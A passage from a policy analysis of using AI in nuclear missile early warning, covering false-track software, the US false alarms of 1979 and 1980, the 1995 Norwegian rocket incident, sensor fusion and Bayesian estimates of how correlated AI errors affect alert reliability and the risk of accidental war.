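The claim that the software discarded no real events matters more for safety, and its strength depends on how many real events the study included. If the mix matched daily operations, 100,000 tracks would contain only about 83 real events. By the 3/*n* rule for events that do not occur in a sample, a perfect record on 83 real events is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.6 per cent. The developers may well have included many more, which would strengthen the result, but the public accounts do not give the number. They also do not make clear whether the developers tested the software on tracks kept out of its training.

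The Space Force has never confirmed that the software entered service, and FORGE, the new ground system, may have absorbed or replaced it. SciTec, which developed FORGE's data processing, announced that the version accepted at Buckley in September 2025 has "AI/ML throughout the stack" (SciTec, 2025). If this is accurate, learned models already process live American missile-warning data, but SciTec did not say whether they clean up images, detect plumes or classify tracks. SciTec had a commercial reason to emphasise AI, since it had announced its sale to another company ten days earlier. Space Operations Command mentioned accuracy, speed and automation in its notice of the same delivery, but not AI.

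SciTec also said that its software makes the warning system much more sensitive, letting crews detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". But John Stengel, the Northrop Grumman executive who described the false-track software to C4ISRNET, said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, which was why crews needed machine learning. A military could therefore use one learned model to find fainter signals and another to remove the extra false tracks. The combined system might be better than the old one, but the military would have to test both models together to find out.

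The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 project, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, is much broader. Companies had until 24 September to submit proposals. The unit wrote in its request, which Peck quoted, that existing tools struggle to separate objects that are close together, track new threats and keep threat models up to date. It wants bidders to show large improvements over current systems in detecting and characterising events and in identifying who caused them. It also wants the software to pass results directly to machines that run automated command and control.

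Mixing sensor data with intelligence reports could create the same false agreement between sources as with the Chinese ship. If intelligence suggests that an attack is likely, the program may give an ambiguous flash a higher score than it would otherwise. This can be statistically reasonable, but a commander who treats that score as independent confirmation of the intelligence is counting the intelligence twice.

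### Why a good model can fail

Developers can now train missile-detection systems on data from large attacks in conventional wars, as well as from tests and space launches. In October 2024, an American crew tracked nearly 200 missiles that Iran had fired, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Seconds Matter*. But those were not intercontinental missiles. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) warns that the lack of data from nuclear conflict could cause AI to fail in a real one.

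Developers can fill the gap with simulated launches. However, a simulation contains only what its developers thought to include, and a model may learn to recognise quirks of the simulator that no real missile has. Researchers are also trying to reduce the labelling needed for training. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes a 2024 competition in which one group of entrants trained detectors on images with a single marked point for each target. This saves labour but cannot provide examples of events that have never happened.

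Both trained models and libraries of fixed signatures need updates to cover new missiles. Stengel said that developers have to add new foreign weapons to the training data so that the system can recognise them. Without an update, a signature library can return no match, which alerts the operator to something unusual. A model trained only to sort tracks into real and false, however, will put an unfamiliar missile in one category or the other, sometimes with a high score. Developers can add an "unknown" category, but they still have to decide how unusual a track must be to go into it.

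The sensors also change, and the planned satellites in lower orbits will produce quite different images. In the ICBM plume calculation, a low-orbit satellite has a signal-to-noise ratio about 900 times higher than one in geosynchronous orbit. The background also moves past it much faster. A model trained on years of high-orbit images would need new data, or at least careful adjustment, before anyone could rely on it for low-orbit images.

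In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles after it apparently mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. A learned model may handle common reflections better than a list of rules, but its training data may not include rare combinations of season, cloud and viewing angle. Older methods have an advantage in these cases because engineers can calculate where a strong reflection is possible from the positions of the Sun and the satellite. A sensible design would keep that check alongside the learned model.

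An opponent could also try to deceive the system by disguising a launch or making something harmless look like one. Research on ordinary image recognition has shown that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a learned model give the wrong answer even when a person would see no difference. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a missile-warning system. It would be harder than in a laboratory, where the researcher controls the image and often knows the model. The plume of an ICBM is also very difficult to hide, though weaker plumes leave more room for deception. Radar confirmation offers some protection, since the opponent would have to fool the radar too.

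AI could also reduce errors by finding faults in the sensors. Agahi suggests using it to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate broken equipment or unreliable data. Learned models suit this task because they can learn what normal readings look like from years of routine operation, without examples of an attack. But a real attack would also look very unusual, so software that could suppress data it classified as faulty might suppress the evidence of an attack. It would be much safer if the software showed the operator the warning and the suspected fault together.

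### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Five American incidents within nine months show that many different parts of a warning system can fail. Early on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported a missile launched from a submarine. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes the conference call that followed. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The radar indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing, so the duty officer did not bring in more senior officials. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

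The most famous alarm came on 9 November 1979, when a test scenario of a Soviet attack appeared as a real attack on NORAD's warning display and on screens at other command centres. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an account by the Defence Secretary, Harold Brown. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and found nothing. The satellites detected no launches either. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the contradictions in less than a minute, and Brown wrote that they had conclusively ruled out an attack in under six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page, gives eight minutes and adds that the test data ran for three.

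By then ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, though the President was not on board. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's national security staff, later wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski with a report of 250 missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

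The National Security Archive found that software running a test on NORAD's computers had somehow transferred the scenario to the live display, so newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape were misleading. After about four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors.

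The alarms of 1980 came from a communications computer at NORAD. It constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began randomly replacing some zeros with twos. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that on 28 May Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took any action.

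On 3 June the same display showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's display was clear for the first twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and soon after 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted a little over half an hour, although Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the displays at the different centres did not match.

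NORAD added an automatic check to catch the error, then ran its computers in the same configuration to look for the cause. On 6 June the false missile warnings returned despite the check. Bomber crews started their engines again, and that alert lasted 17 minutes. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper from the same month, attributed the errors to a bad chip, but Brown later told Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests. NORAD changed the format of its line checks, added software to compare each outgoing message with the data behind it, and installed a screen that let its staff see for the first time what it was sending to the other centres.

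### Whether AI would have helped

AI would have been most likely to prevent the October 1979 alarm. A model trained on radar tracks of falling debris might have recognised the rocket, but so might a better check against the catalogue of objects in orbit. The radar's "high confidence" shows why confidence scores should be treated with caution, because a system can assign a high score to the quality of a track and still misidentify the object.

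A better detector at the satellite ground station would not have prevented the false alarm of November 1979, because the false data entered the system after that point. The data came from a scenario designed to resemble a Soviet attack. An AI model at NORAD that assessed only the warning display could have made things worse. Nobody has recordings of a real mass attack, so developers would have to train such a model largely on similar scenarios, and it might have rated this one as very likely to be real. Staff could easily find the error by checking whether any satellite or radar had detected the missiles on the display, and a simple rule could make that check automatically.

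A model that monitored messages might have noticed the sudden jumps in June 1980. NORAD eventually compared what went into each message with what came out, which was simpler and easier to verify. NORAD's first automatic check had failed even though engineers built it to catch an error they had just seen, which is a reason not to rely on any single monitor, whether or not it uses machine learning.

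AI could also have removed some of the clues that exposed these errors. In June 1980 the command centres became suspicious partly because their displays disagreed. In November 1979 Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's picture with data they received directly from the sensors. A program that combined everything into one consistent picture for all the centres might have hidden those contradictions. If a military adopts such a program, each centre should still receive some sensor data that has not passed through it.

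## Judging the size, origin and target of an attack

Once crews have decided that a missile is real, they begin attack characterisation, which uses satellite and radar tracks to produce a short statement for commanders. The statement gives the number and type of missiles, the country they came from, the areas they are likely to hit, and how confident the assessors are. Commanders need these details as well as the detection itself because a President would respond very differently to one missile heading for the open ocean than to 200 heading for American silos.

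The statement develops over several minutes. In the master's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) worked out a timetable for the American system of the early 1980s. Within about 30 seconds of a launch, a first report flagged a possible missile. Over the next minute and a half, satellite data gave a launch point and a direction. Radar confirmation of an ICBM came between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch. In the meantime, NORAD's staff called the sensor sites to check the reading, compared the object with the catalogue of satellites, looked for solar activity and asked intelligence officers what they knew.

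The first reports can sound more definite than they are. In the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed, crews who warn regional forces announce single or multiple launches from the "nearest country of launch origin". The country named is the one closest to the launch point, and if the missile came from a submarine, that country may not have been involved.

### What physics can and cannot settle

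The trajectory is the most reliable part of the assessment once a ballistic missile's engines have stopped, because a few accurate measurements of position and speed are then enough to calculate where it will land. While the engines are burning, the predicted impact point keeps changing. For a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, one metre per second of extra speed moves the impact point by roughly six kilometres. Near the end of its burn, a missile might gain 50 metres per second every second, so one more second of thrust would move the impact point by about 300 kilometres.

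Early predictions of where a missile will land cover a wide area, which may include countries that are not under attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands during training. According to Hart and Goldwater, early data on one of them gave an unusual spread of possible impact points, and American commanders met to assess the threat.

A missile with several warheads takes longer to assess. After the main engines stop, a small vehicle carrying the warheads may manoeuvre for several more minutes and release each one on a slightly different path. This vehicle's exhaust is much fainter than the main engines' plume. Hypersonic glide vehicles are even harder to assess because they can steer during flight, and radar crews may not know the target until late.

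Early warning systems can get even the number of missiles wrong. Marsh notes that if a satellite and a radar place the same launch in different locations, the system may display two missiles. Four or five missiles can look like 30, especially with debris around them.

Sensors can often identify the type of missile from its plume and flight, but they cannot detect what kind of warhead it carries. China's DF-26, for example, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In November 2024 Russia fired a nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile without nuclear warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and told the United States shortly beforehand. The missile's plume would have looked much the same if the warheads had been nuclear. In the 2000s the US Congress refused to fund a plan to put conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles, partly because it worried that Russia might mistake a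 launch for a nuclear attack.

Sensors also cannot show whether anyone authorised the launch. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The Pakistani air force tracked it across the border but could not have told from the track that the launch was a mistake.

AI could improve the parts of the assessment that depend on measurement, by estimating a missile's trajectory sooner or separating warheads from debris. But however much plume data a model is trained on, it cannot use a plume to detect whether the warhead is nuclear. If it gives a 70 per cent chance that a missile is nuclear, most of that figure must come from context, such as who fired the missile and how bad the crisis is. Commanders could easily mistake this intelligence judgement for a measurement.

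### How a warning moves up through the conferences

American commanders test their assessment in a series of conferences, each with more senior people than the last. In Marsh's account, a duty officer at any of four command posts could call a missile display conference to examine a possible launch. If the sensor sites confirmed what NORAD was seeing, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference. This brought in senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they could begin protective steps such as preparing bombers for take-off. The last stage was a missile attack conference with the President, which nobody had called as of 1985.

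The 2011 instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences instead. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes a similar progression today, from sessions that assess the warning data to a missile attack conference that coordinates the response. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not the Peter Hayes who analysed the instruction.)

NORAD's commander also stated whether confidence was high or low. High confidence meant that more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat, so everyone on the call knew what evidence supported it. A learned model's score of 0.97 has no such fixed meaning, because it may come from a single sensor and depends on how well the training data matched the event.

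Published accounts differ on how much confirmation the American system needs before it raises an alert. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that two independent sensor systems must detect a threat before the system triggers an alert. According to Marsh, the first conference could begin with satellite data alone, and NORAD could call the second with low confidence. The rules may have become stricter since 1985, or the two accounts may mean different things by an alert.

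Marsh obtained the number of conferences from NORAD, and Hayes reproduces the figures.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

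Staff held about seven routine conferences a day and evaluated a possible threat two or three times a week. Only six of the 999 possible threats led to a threat assessment conference, all between 1978 and 1980. Hayes writes that conferences on possible threats increased four-fold, which is right if one compares 1983 with the average for 1977 to 1979. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

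Marsh treats all six as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch. This is true of the November 1979 alarm, which began in NORAD's computers, but not of the March 1980 alarm, when real missiles were mistaken for a threat. After 1980, NORAD became more likely to stop and look for a fault if a site could not confirm its data. That may be why there were no more threat assessment conferences in the next three years, even though possible threats kept increasing.

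The figures are good evidence that people could dismiss a large number of harmless events. They cannot show how well the same people would have recognised a real attack, because none occurred. They are also more than forty years old, and Hayes could find no equivalent public data for today's system.

Marsh thought a large launch would be easier to judge than a small one, because nobody would fire hundreds of missiles by accident. But the false display of November 1979 showed more than 200 missiles, so a large number is evidence of a real attack only if it comes from the sensors. A single missile is hard to judge even with perfect data.

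### Four kinds of reporting error

STRATCOM's instruction defines four errors that crews can make when they report a missile. The definitions apply to warning for regional forces, not to warning of an attack on North America. But the two warning services share satellites and a ground station, and similar mistakes could happen in either.

A false report describes an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. The crew has to cancel it at once, by data message and by voice. An AI system could produce one by classifying a reflection as a launch and passing it on before anyone checked it. That report would also be harder to cancel, because other software might already have used it to raise a threat score or write a briefing. Deleting the original would not necessarily correct either.

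A mission failure occurs when an operator does not release a real missile event that meets the criteria. If a learned model has already removed the track, the operator has made no decision, so an investigator who looks only at what operators did may never find the error. Any rules for AI in this role would also need to count the events that software discards.

In a double release, one crew reports the same missile under two track numbers. Good fusion software should make this rarer, since matching duplicate tracks is one of its main functions. But if engineers set it to merge tracks too readily, it may count two missiles fired close together as one. None of the four categories covers that mistake, which would make an attack look smaller than it is.

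Event mistyping includes reporting a short-range regional missile as one that belongs in the strategic warning system, or the reverse. The instruction stresses correct typing because it prompts actions at both levels. A learned model could mistype an unfamiliar missile. Every site using that model would probably make the same mistake, whereas separate human crews might disagree.

If a system fault keeps producing errors, the instruction allows crews to disable the equipment that sends out their reports. They could also disable a faulty AI tool, but only if they still had another way to assess the attack.

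### Combining many sources into one picture

Fusion software works out which detections belong to the same object, combines their measurements into one track, and may then estimate how likely an attack is. Rule-based programs have done much of this for decades. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do it faster and with more varied data, and think it highly likely that this work has begun. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but considered its use in connected systems "all but certain".

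Combining sources is valuable when they are independent. Suppose the odds of an attack are one in a million before any report arrives, and a satellite report is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than at other times. The report raises the odds to about one in 1,000. An independent radar report of equal strength then raises them to roughly even. But if the software accepted a weak radar echo only because the satellite had already reported a missile there, the radar report adds much less, possibly nothing. A program that treats the reports as independent could then give a 50 per cent chance of attack when the right figure is close to 0.1 per cent.

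A calculation in Marsh's thesis shows how much protection depends on this independence. If there were one false alarm a year across both kinds of sensor, two unrelated alarms would overlap for long enough to lead to retaliation against a supposed ICBM attack about once in 19,500 years. If only one false alarm in a hundred came from a shared failure that corrupted both kinds of data, the average wait would fall to about 100 years.

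Independent reports can also mislead when they are combined. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, a large force of Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and Soviet naval movements. According to an account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the aircraft over Turkey were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of a mechanical failure, and the naval movements were a routine exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination might trigger NATO's plans for nuclear strikes. Software with access to the president's travel plans could have checked the fighters against them, but it would probably have struggled to identify the swans.

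The sources may also meet different standards. Regional crews accept more false reports in exchange for speed, so software that feeds their reports into the strategic picture must allow for this. Hays raises a similar problem with the large new satellite constellations, whose data may be less reliable than data from the certified warning satellites, and asks how much weight commanders should give such data. The answer is not yet clear. A fused picture can make the problem worse by showing a track from a certified satellite and one from an untested commercial sensor in the same way.

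Errors can also enter from outside the nuclear system. Saltini and colleagues point out that most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions. Shanahan worries that a flawed output from an intelligence or conventional system could pass through several others and reach leaders who do not know that AI was involved. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship spread through the military in much this way, although it never reached the nuclear warning system. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A commander would then know where to look for mistakes, although the assessments would be no more accurate.

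Language models add another risk because they rewrite the evidence. A sensor site might report "one possible launch, satellite only, low confidence". A summary for a general could shorten this to "one launch detected", and a second summary might add the name of a country. Both summaries are easier to read than the original, but they leave out the uncertainty, which the President would need to know about. People also leave out such details, but a general can ask an officer what the original report said, and the officer may remember the doubt.

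No public test has measured how often language models overstate the evidence when they summarise missile warnings. The closest evidence comes from Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), who found that language models' summaries of research papers were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may overgeneralise less. A simple precaution would be to keep the confidence level and the list of sensors in fixed fields that the model cannot rewrite.

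Supporters of AI in early warning think that sensor fusion could make mistakes easier to find. Software can compare every sensor at once and flag when a satellite shows 50 missiles but a radar shows none. A tired crew might miss this, particularly as the number of satellites grows. Hays argues that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences with more people. On the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Pranay Vaddi says that faster detection might give a President more time and information to make a prudent decision. Chris McGuire, who also worked at the White House, calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "profoundly wrong".

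Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside the data to see that the alarm was false.

Lin is probably right about software that had access only to NORAD's display, but software connected directly to the satellites and radars could have registered that those sensors had detected nothing. The case for fusion is therefore strongest when the software takes data directly from the sensors and shows where their readings conflict, and much weaker when it resolves the conflicts itself and gives the commander only the result.

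### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar was working properly and detected it soon afterwards, but the rocket's early flight resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

A single missile could not have destroyed Russia's nuclear forces, but Russian planners feared that the United States might explode one warhead high above the country to blind its radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, his nuclear briefcase was switched on, and he consulted his senior military advisers. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near the Arctic islands of Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

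Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and some suspect that he exaggerated the episode to look strong during the unpopular war in Chechnya. No public evidence shows that he came close to ordering a launch. But the warning reached the President even though the crew had the correct number of missiles and roughly the right launch area.

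The radar crew never received the most useful information, a letter in which Norway had told Russia about the research rocket launch weeks in advance. A more sensitive detector would not have helped. A learned model might have recognised a research rocket, but this one was larger than those scientists had previously launched from Andøya, so records of earlier flights could have been a poor guide.

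Software could do well at matching launch notices to new tracks. A language model could pick the notices out of diplomatic messages, although a shared list of announced launches, which notification agreements are meant to provide, would be simpler and easier to check. The software should not cancel a warning when it finds a matching notice, since an attacker could announce a research flight as cover. It should show the crew the notice beside the track and keep tracking the rocket until its path shows where it will land.

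## Fast warning against certain warning

The Russian radar crew that detected the Norwegian rocket in 1995 learned that it was harmless by continuing to track it. Waiting usually makes a warning more reliable, but it leaves the country's leader fewer minutes to respond if the attack is real. AI might ease this trade-off by extracting more information from the first seconds of data, although it could also make an early warning look more certain than it is.

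### Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed launches but increases false alarms. Marsh's claim that nobody can reduce one of these errors without increasing the other holds only while the evidence and the software stay the same. Another minute of tracking makes real and false events easier to tell apart, so both errors can become rarer. Better software can achieve this without the extra minute, which is the main attraction of AI here.

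The right threshold depends on what people will do when the alarm sounds. If *p* is the probability that an attack is real, acting on the alarm makes sense when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (cost of acting on a false alarm) / (cost of not acting on a real attack)

If staying in the open during a real attack is 1,000 times worse than sheltering for nothing, troops should take cover even when the chance of attack is about one in 1,000. A President who launches nuclear missiles by mistake starts a nuclear war, so that decision needs far stronger evidence. An event can justify waking a general but nothing more, so an AI tool with a single threshold would suit only one of these decisions.

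*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, analyses the choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. The better choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving and whether the signals are independent, because waiting for a second signal helps little if it will only repeat the mistake in the first.

### Why regional crews accept more false reports

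US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) applies this reasoning by accepting more false reports in its "assured" regional warning than in its warning of an attack on North America. A false regional report may send soldiers to a shelter for ten minutes, while a false report of an attack on North America could reach the President, who can order a nuclear launch.

Regional crews also save time in how they report. According to Hayes, in 2011 the Army had ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received satellite data directly, which was faster than sending it through Colorado. Crews there announced a launch by voice at once. The Missile Warning Center then worked out whether the launch was real, and gave the regional forces a "worst case" in the meantime.

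The two-action release procedure, which a site commander can relax in a crisis or war, offers only limited protection against false reports. Hayes stresses that it differs from a two-person rule, since the same operator can take both actions. It prevents slips of the hand, but an operator who has misread the screen will still take both actions.

There is a good argument for dropping the second action in wartime, when real missiles are more likely and seconds can save lives. But a crisis is also when a false report can do the most harm, especially near a nuclear-armed state. Hayes worries that a regional mistake could now spread within seconds through a centralised global system. If AI drafted the reports, a single press might be the only human action before a faulty detection reached every command centre in the region. Governments that drop the second action for regional warning should make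 sure the relaxed setting cannot carry over to strategic warning through shared equipment.

### How likely is it that an alert is real?

A detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Bayes' rule explains why. In words, the probability that an alert is real is the share of all alerts that real attacks cause. In symbols, with *A* for an attack and *W* for a warning,

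P(*A* | *W*) = P(*W* | *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*W* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*W* | not *A*) P(not *A*)]

P(*A*), the prior, is the probability assigned to an attack before the warning arrives. P(*W* | *A*) is the probability of a warning if there is an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) applies this rule to the American nuclear command system, whose sensors can miss attacks and raise false alerts.

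In an illustrative case, a satellite channel detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 100,000 years, the channel would detect about 99 of about 100 attacks and raise 100,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1 per cent of its alerts would be real.

Suppose commanders add a radar channel that also detects 99 per cent of attacks but repeats only one in 1,000 of the satellite's false alarms. If they require both channels to agree, they will detect about 98 of the 100 attacks and receive 100 false alarms. An alert will then have a 49 per cent chance of being real. The second channel improves the odds that an alert is real almost a thousandfold, but commanders miss two attacks in 100 instead of one.

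Next, suppose that both channels use the same AI component, which causes 10 per cent of the false alarms to appear in both. That produces 10,000 shared false alarms, and another 90 of the remaining 90,000 appear in both by coincidence. Only 98 of the resulting 10,188 alerts are real, so the chance that an alert is real falls to about 1 per cent. The commanders still see two channels agreeing, but that agreement now gives them almost no protection against false alarms.

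An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the last column of the table raises the annual chance of attack a hundredfold, to one in ten, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Chance an alert is real, normal times | Chance an alert is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two independent channels | 0.001 | 49% | 99% |
| Two channels with a shared AI component | 0.101 | 1% | 49% |

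Even at 99 per cent certainty, there is a one in a hundred chance that a President who launches will be attacking a country that has fired nothing. With the shared component, the chance is about one in two.

### What this means for rules on independence

In 1987 Ashton Carter, who later became US Defence Secretary, considered whether redundant sensors could give false reports at the same time. According to notes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), he thought this very unlikely unless the sensors had a common way of failing, in which case the system might defeat itself.

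In the worked example, a small overlap between the two channels is enough to make most alerts false in normal times. If the AI component carried only 1 per cent of the false alarms into both channels, the chance that an alert is real would be about 8 per cent. If it carried one in 1,000, which is as rare as both channels giving a false alarm by coincidence, the chance would be 33 per cent. A rule that requires the channels to be only mostly separate would therefore achieve very little.

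A shared component could still be worth having if it removed nearly all false alarms. Suppose it removed 80 per cent of them, the figure claimed for the Space Force's false-track software, and 10 per cent of the rest still reached both channels. An alert would then have about a 5 per cent chance of being real, compared with 49 per cent for the two older, noisier channels that share nothing. To match them, the shared component would have to remove about 99 per cent of false alarms. A military that tested each channel separately would see a large improvement in both and could easily conclude that the new system was safer.

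A rule on independence should therefore cover how often the channels are wrong together, as well as how often each is wrong. Buying the software from two companies does not ensure independence, because their models may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same simulated attacks or receive data from the same faulty clock or message processor. A shared component can also cause missed attacks. If satellites and radars use the same model, both might discard a new type of missile as debris.

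The crisis column uses a higher prior, which comes from intelligence and which AI may also affect. If an AI forecast wrongly raises that prior a hundredfold, commanders will believe that an alert from the system with the shared component has a 49 per cent chance of being real when the true figure is 1 per cent. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes a Cold War example from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, when intelligence was already positive, a false alarm from one type of sensor could therefore have been enough. In the worked example, that combination of intelligence and a single sensor alarm means a 9 per cent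 chance that the attack is real.

Blair also found that in a crisis NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. A military that kept this rule would have to decide how it applied to AI. If a model crashed or began to produce nonsense, commanders might mistake the software failure for enemy action.

### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

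Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war from false alarm records. Marsh compared two versions of launch on warning. In one, the President may fire when a single type of sensor reports an attack. In the other, which she calls launch under attack, both satellites and radar must report one. She used NORAD's six threat assessment conferences to estimate a rate of one serious false alarm a year. At that rate, if the President fired on the first alarm from a single type of sensor, an accidental war would start after one year on average. She treats this as a minimum, since a President might well decide not to fire.

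If both types of sensor have to agree, her minimum rises to about 19,500 years for a supposed ICBM attack and 58,400 years for a supposed attack from submarines. The submarine figure is higher because the missiles have a shorter flight, which leaves less time for two alarms to overlap. She assumes that false alarms arrive at random, that firing the missiles takes three minutes and, most importantly, that alarms on different sensors are unrelated.

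The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. In a 1984 study, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every conference that evaluated a possible threat, but Marsh objected that NORAD resolved nearly all of these routinely. Counting all 999 conferences, instead of only the six that went further, multiplies the alarm rate by more than 160.

The same researchers and the political scientist Michael Wallace then studied how long alarms last. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning during a lengthy crisis, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time. This figure does not account for how often crises happen. A low rate of unresolved alarms would be enough to produce it. At the 1983 rate, two countries with similar systems would together evaluate about 42 possible threats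 in a thirty-day crisis. If one in 60 remained unresolved when time ran out, the chance of at least one such case would be about 50 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probability that commanders pass one to the leader and that the leader launches. They assumed that the most likely frequency of crises is about one every fifty years, that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, and that during one, a warning from a single type of sensor can be enough for a launch. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

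The median estimate of the annual chance of inadvertent war was 0.9 per cent and the mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis lowered the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent. The ranges are wide because some of the most important inputs are unknown. For the probability that a leader would launch after a serious false alarm in a crisis, the study gave every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. It also used alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 and treated the Russian system as equivalent to the American one. The historical record rules out only the top of the range, because an average risk much above 6 per cent a year is hard to reconcile with the roughly fifty years since 1975 without an inadvertent war.

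Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that he thinks the method holds promise for nuclear deterrence but needs much more research. It has worked well in nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers can test many of the parts, but nobody can test how often a President would believe a false alarm.

The models are more useful for comparing changes than for predicting war. In a 2013 result directly relevant to AI, Barrett and colleagues found that reducing the number of false alarms in their model lowered the risk of war by a smaller proportion. This happened because their statistical method infers how likely commanders are to pass on a serious alarm from how many they have dismissed in the past. With fewer dismissed alarms, there is less evidence that commanders will dismiss the next one. Something similar could happen in reality, since crews who rarely see a false alarm may be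 quicker to believe one.

### Which minutes can AI save?

Marsh's 1985 timetable is old but unusually complete, so it is useful for finding where AI might save time. The table gives minutes after launch for an ICBM with a 30-minute flight and a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight.

| Step | ICBM | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a possible launch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satellite report with launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
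| System labels it a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander states high or low confidence | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch, if firing takes 3 minutes | 27 | 9 |
| Last moment to order a launch, if firing takes 6 minutes | 24 | 6 |
| Time left for the President | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

Marsh thought firing would more realistically take six minutes, because people would be shocked and confused. In that case, a submarine attack leaves the President no time if commanders wait for radar.

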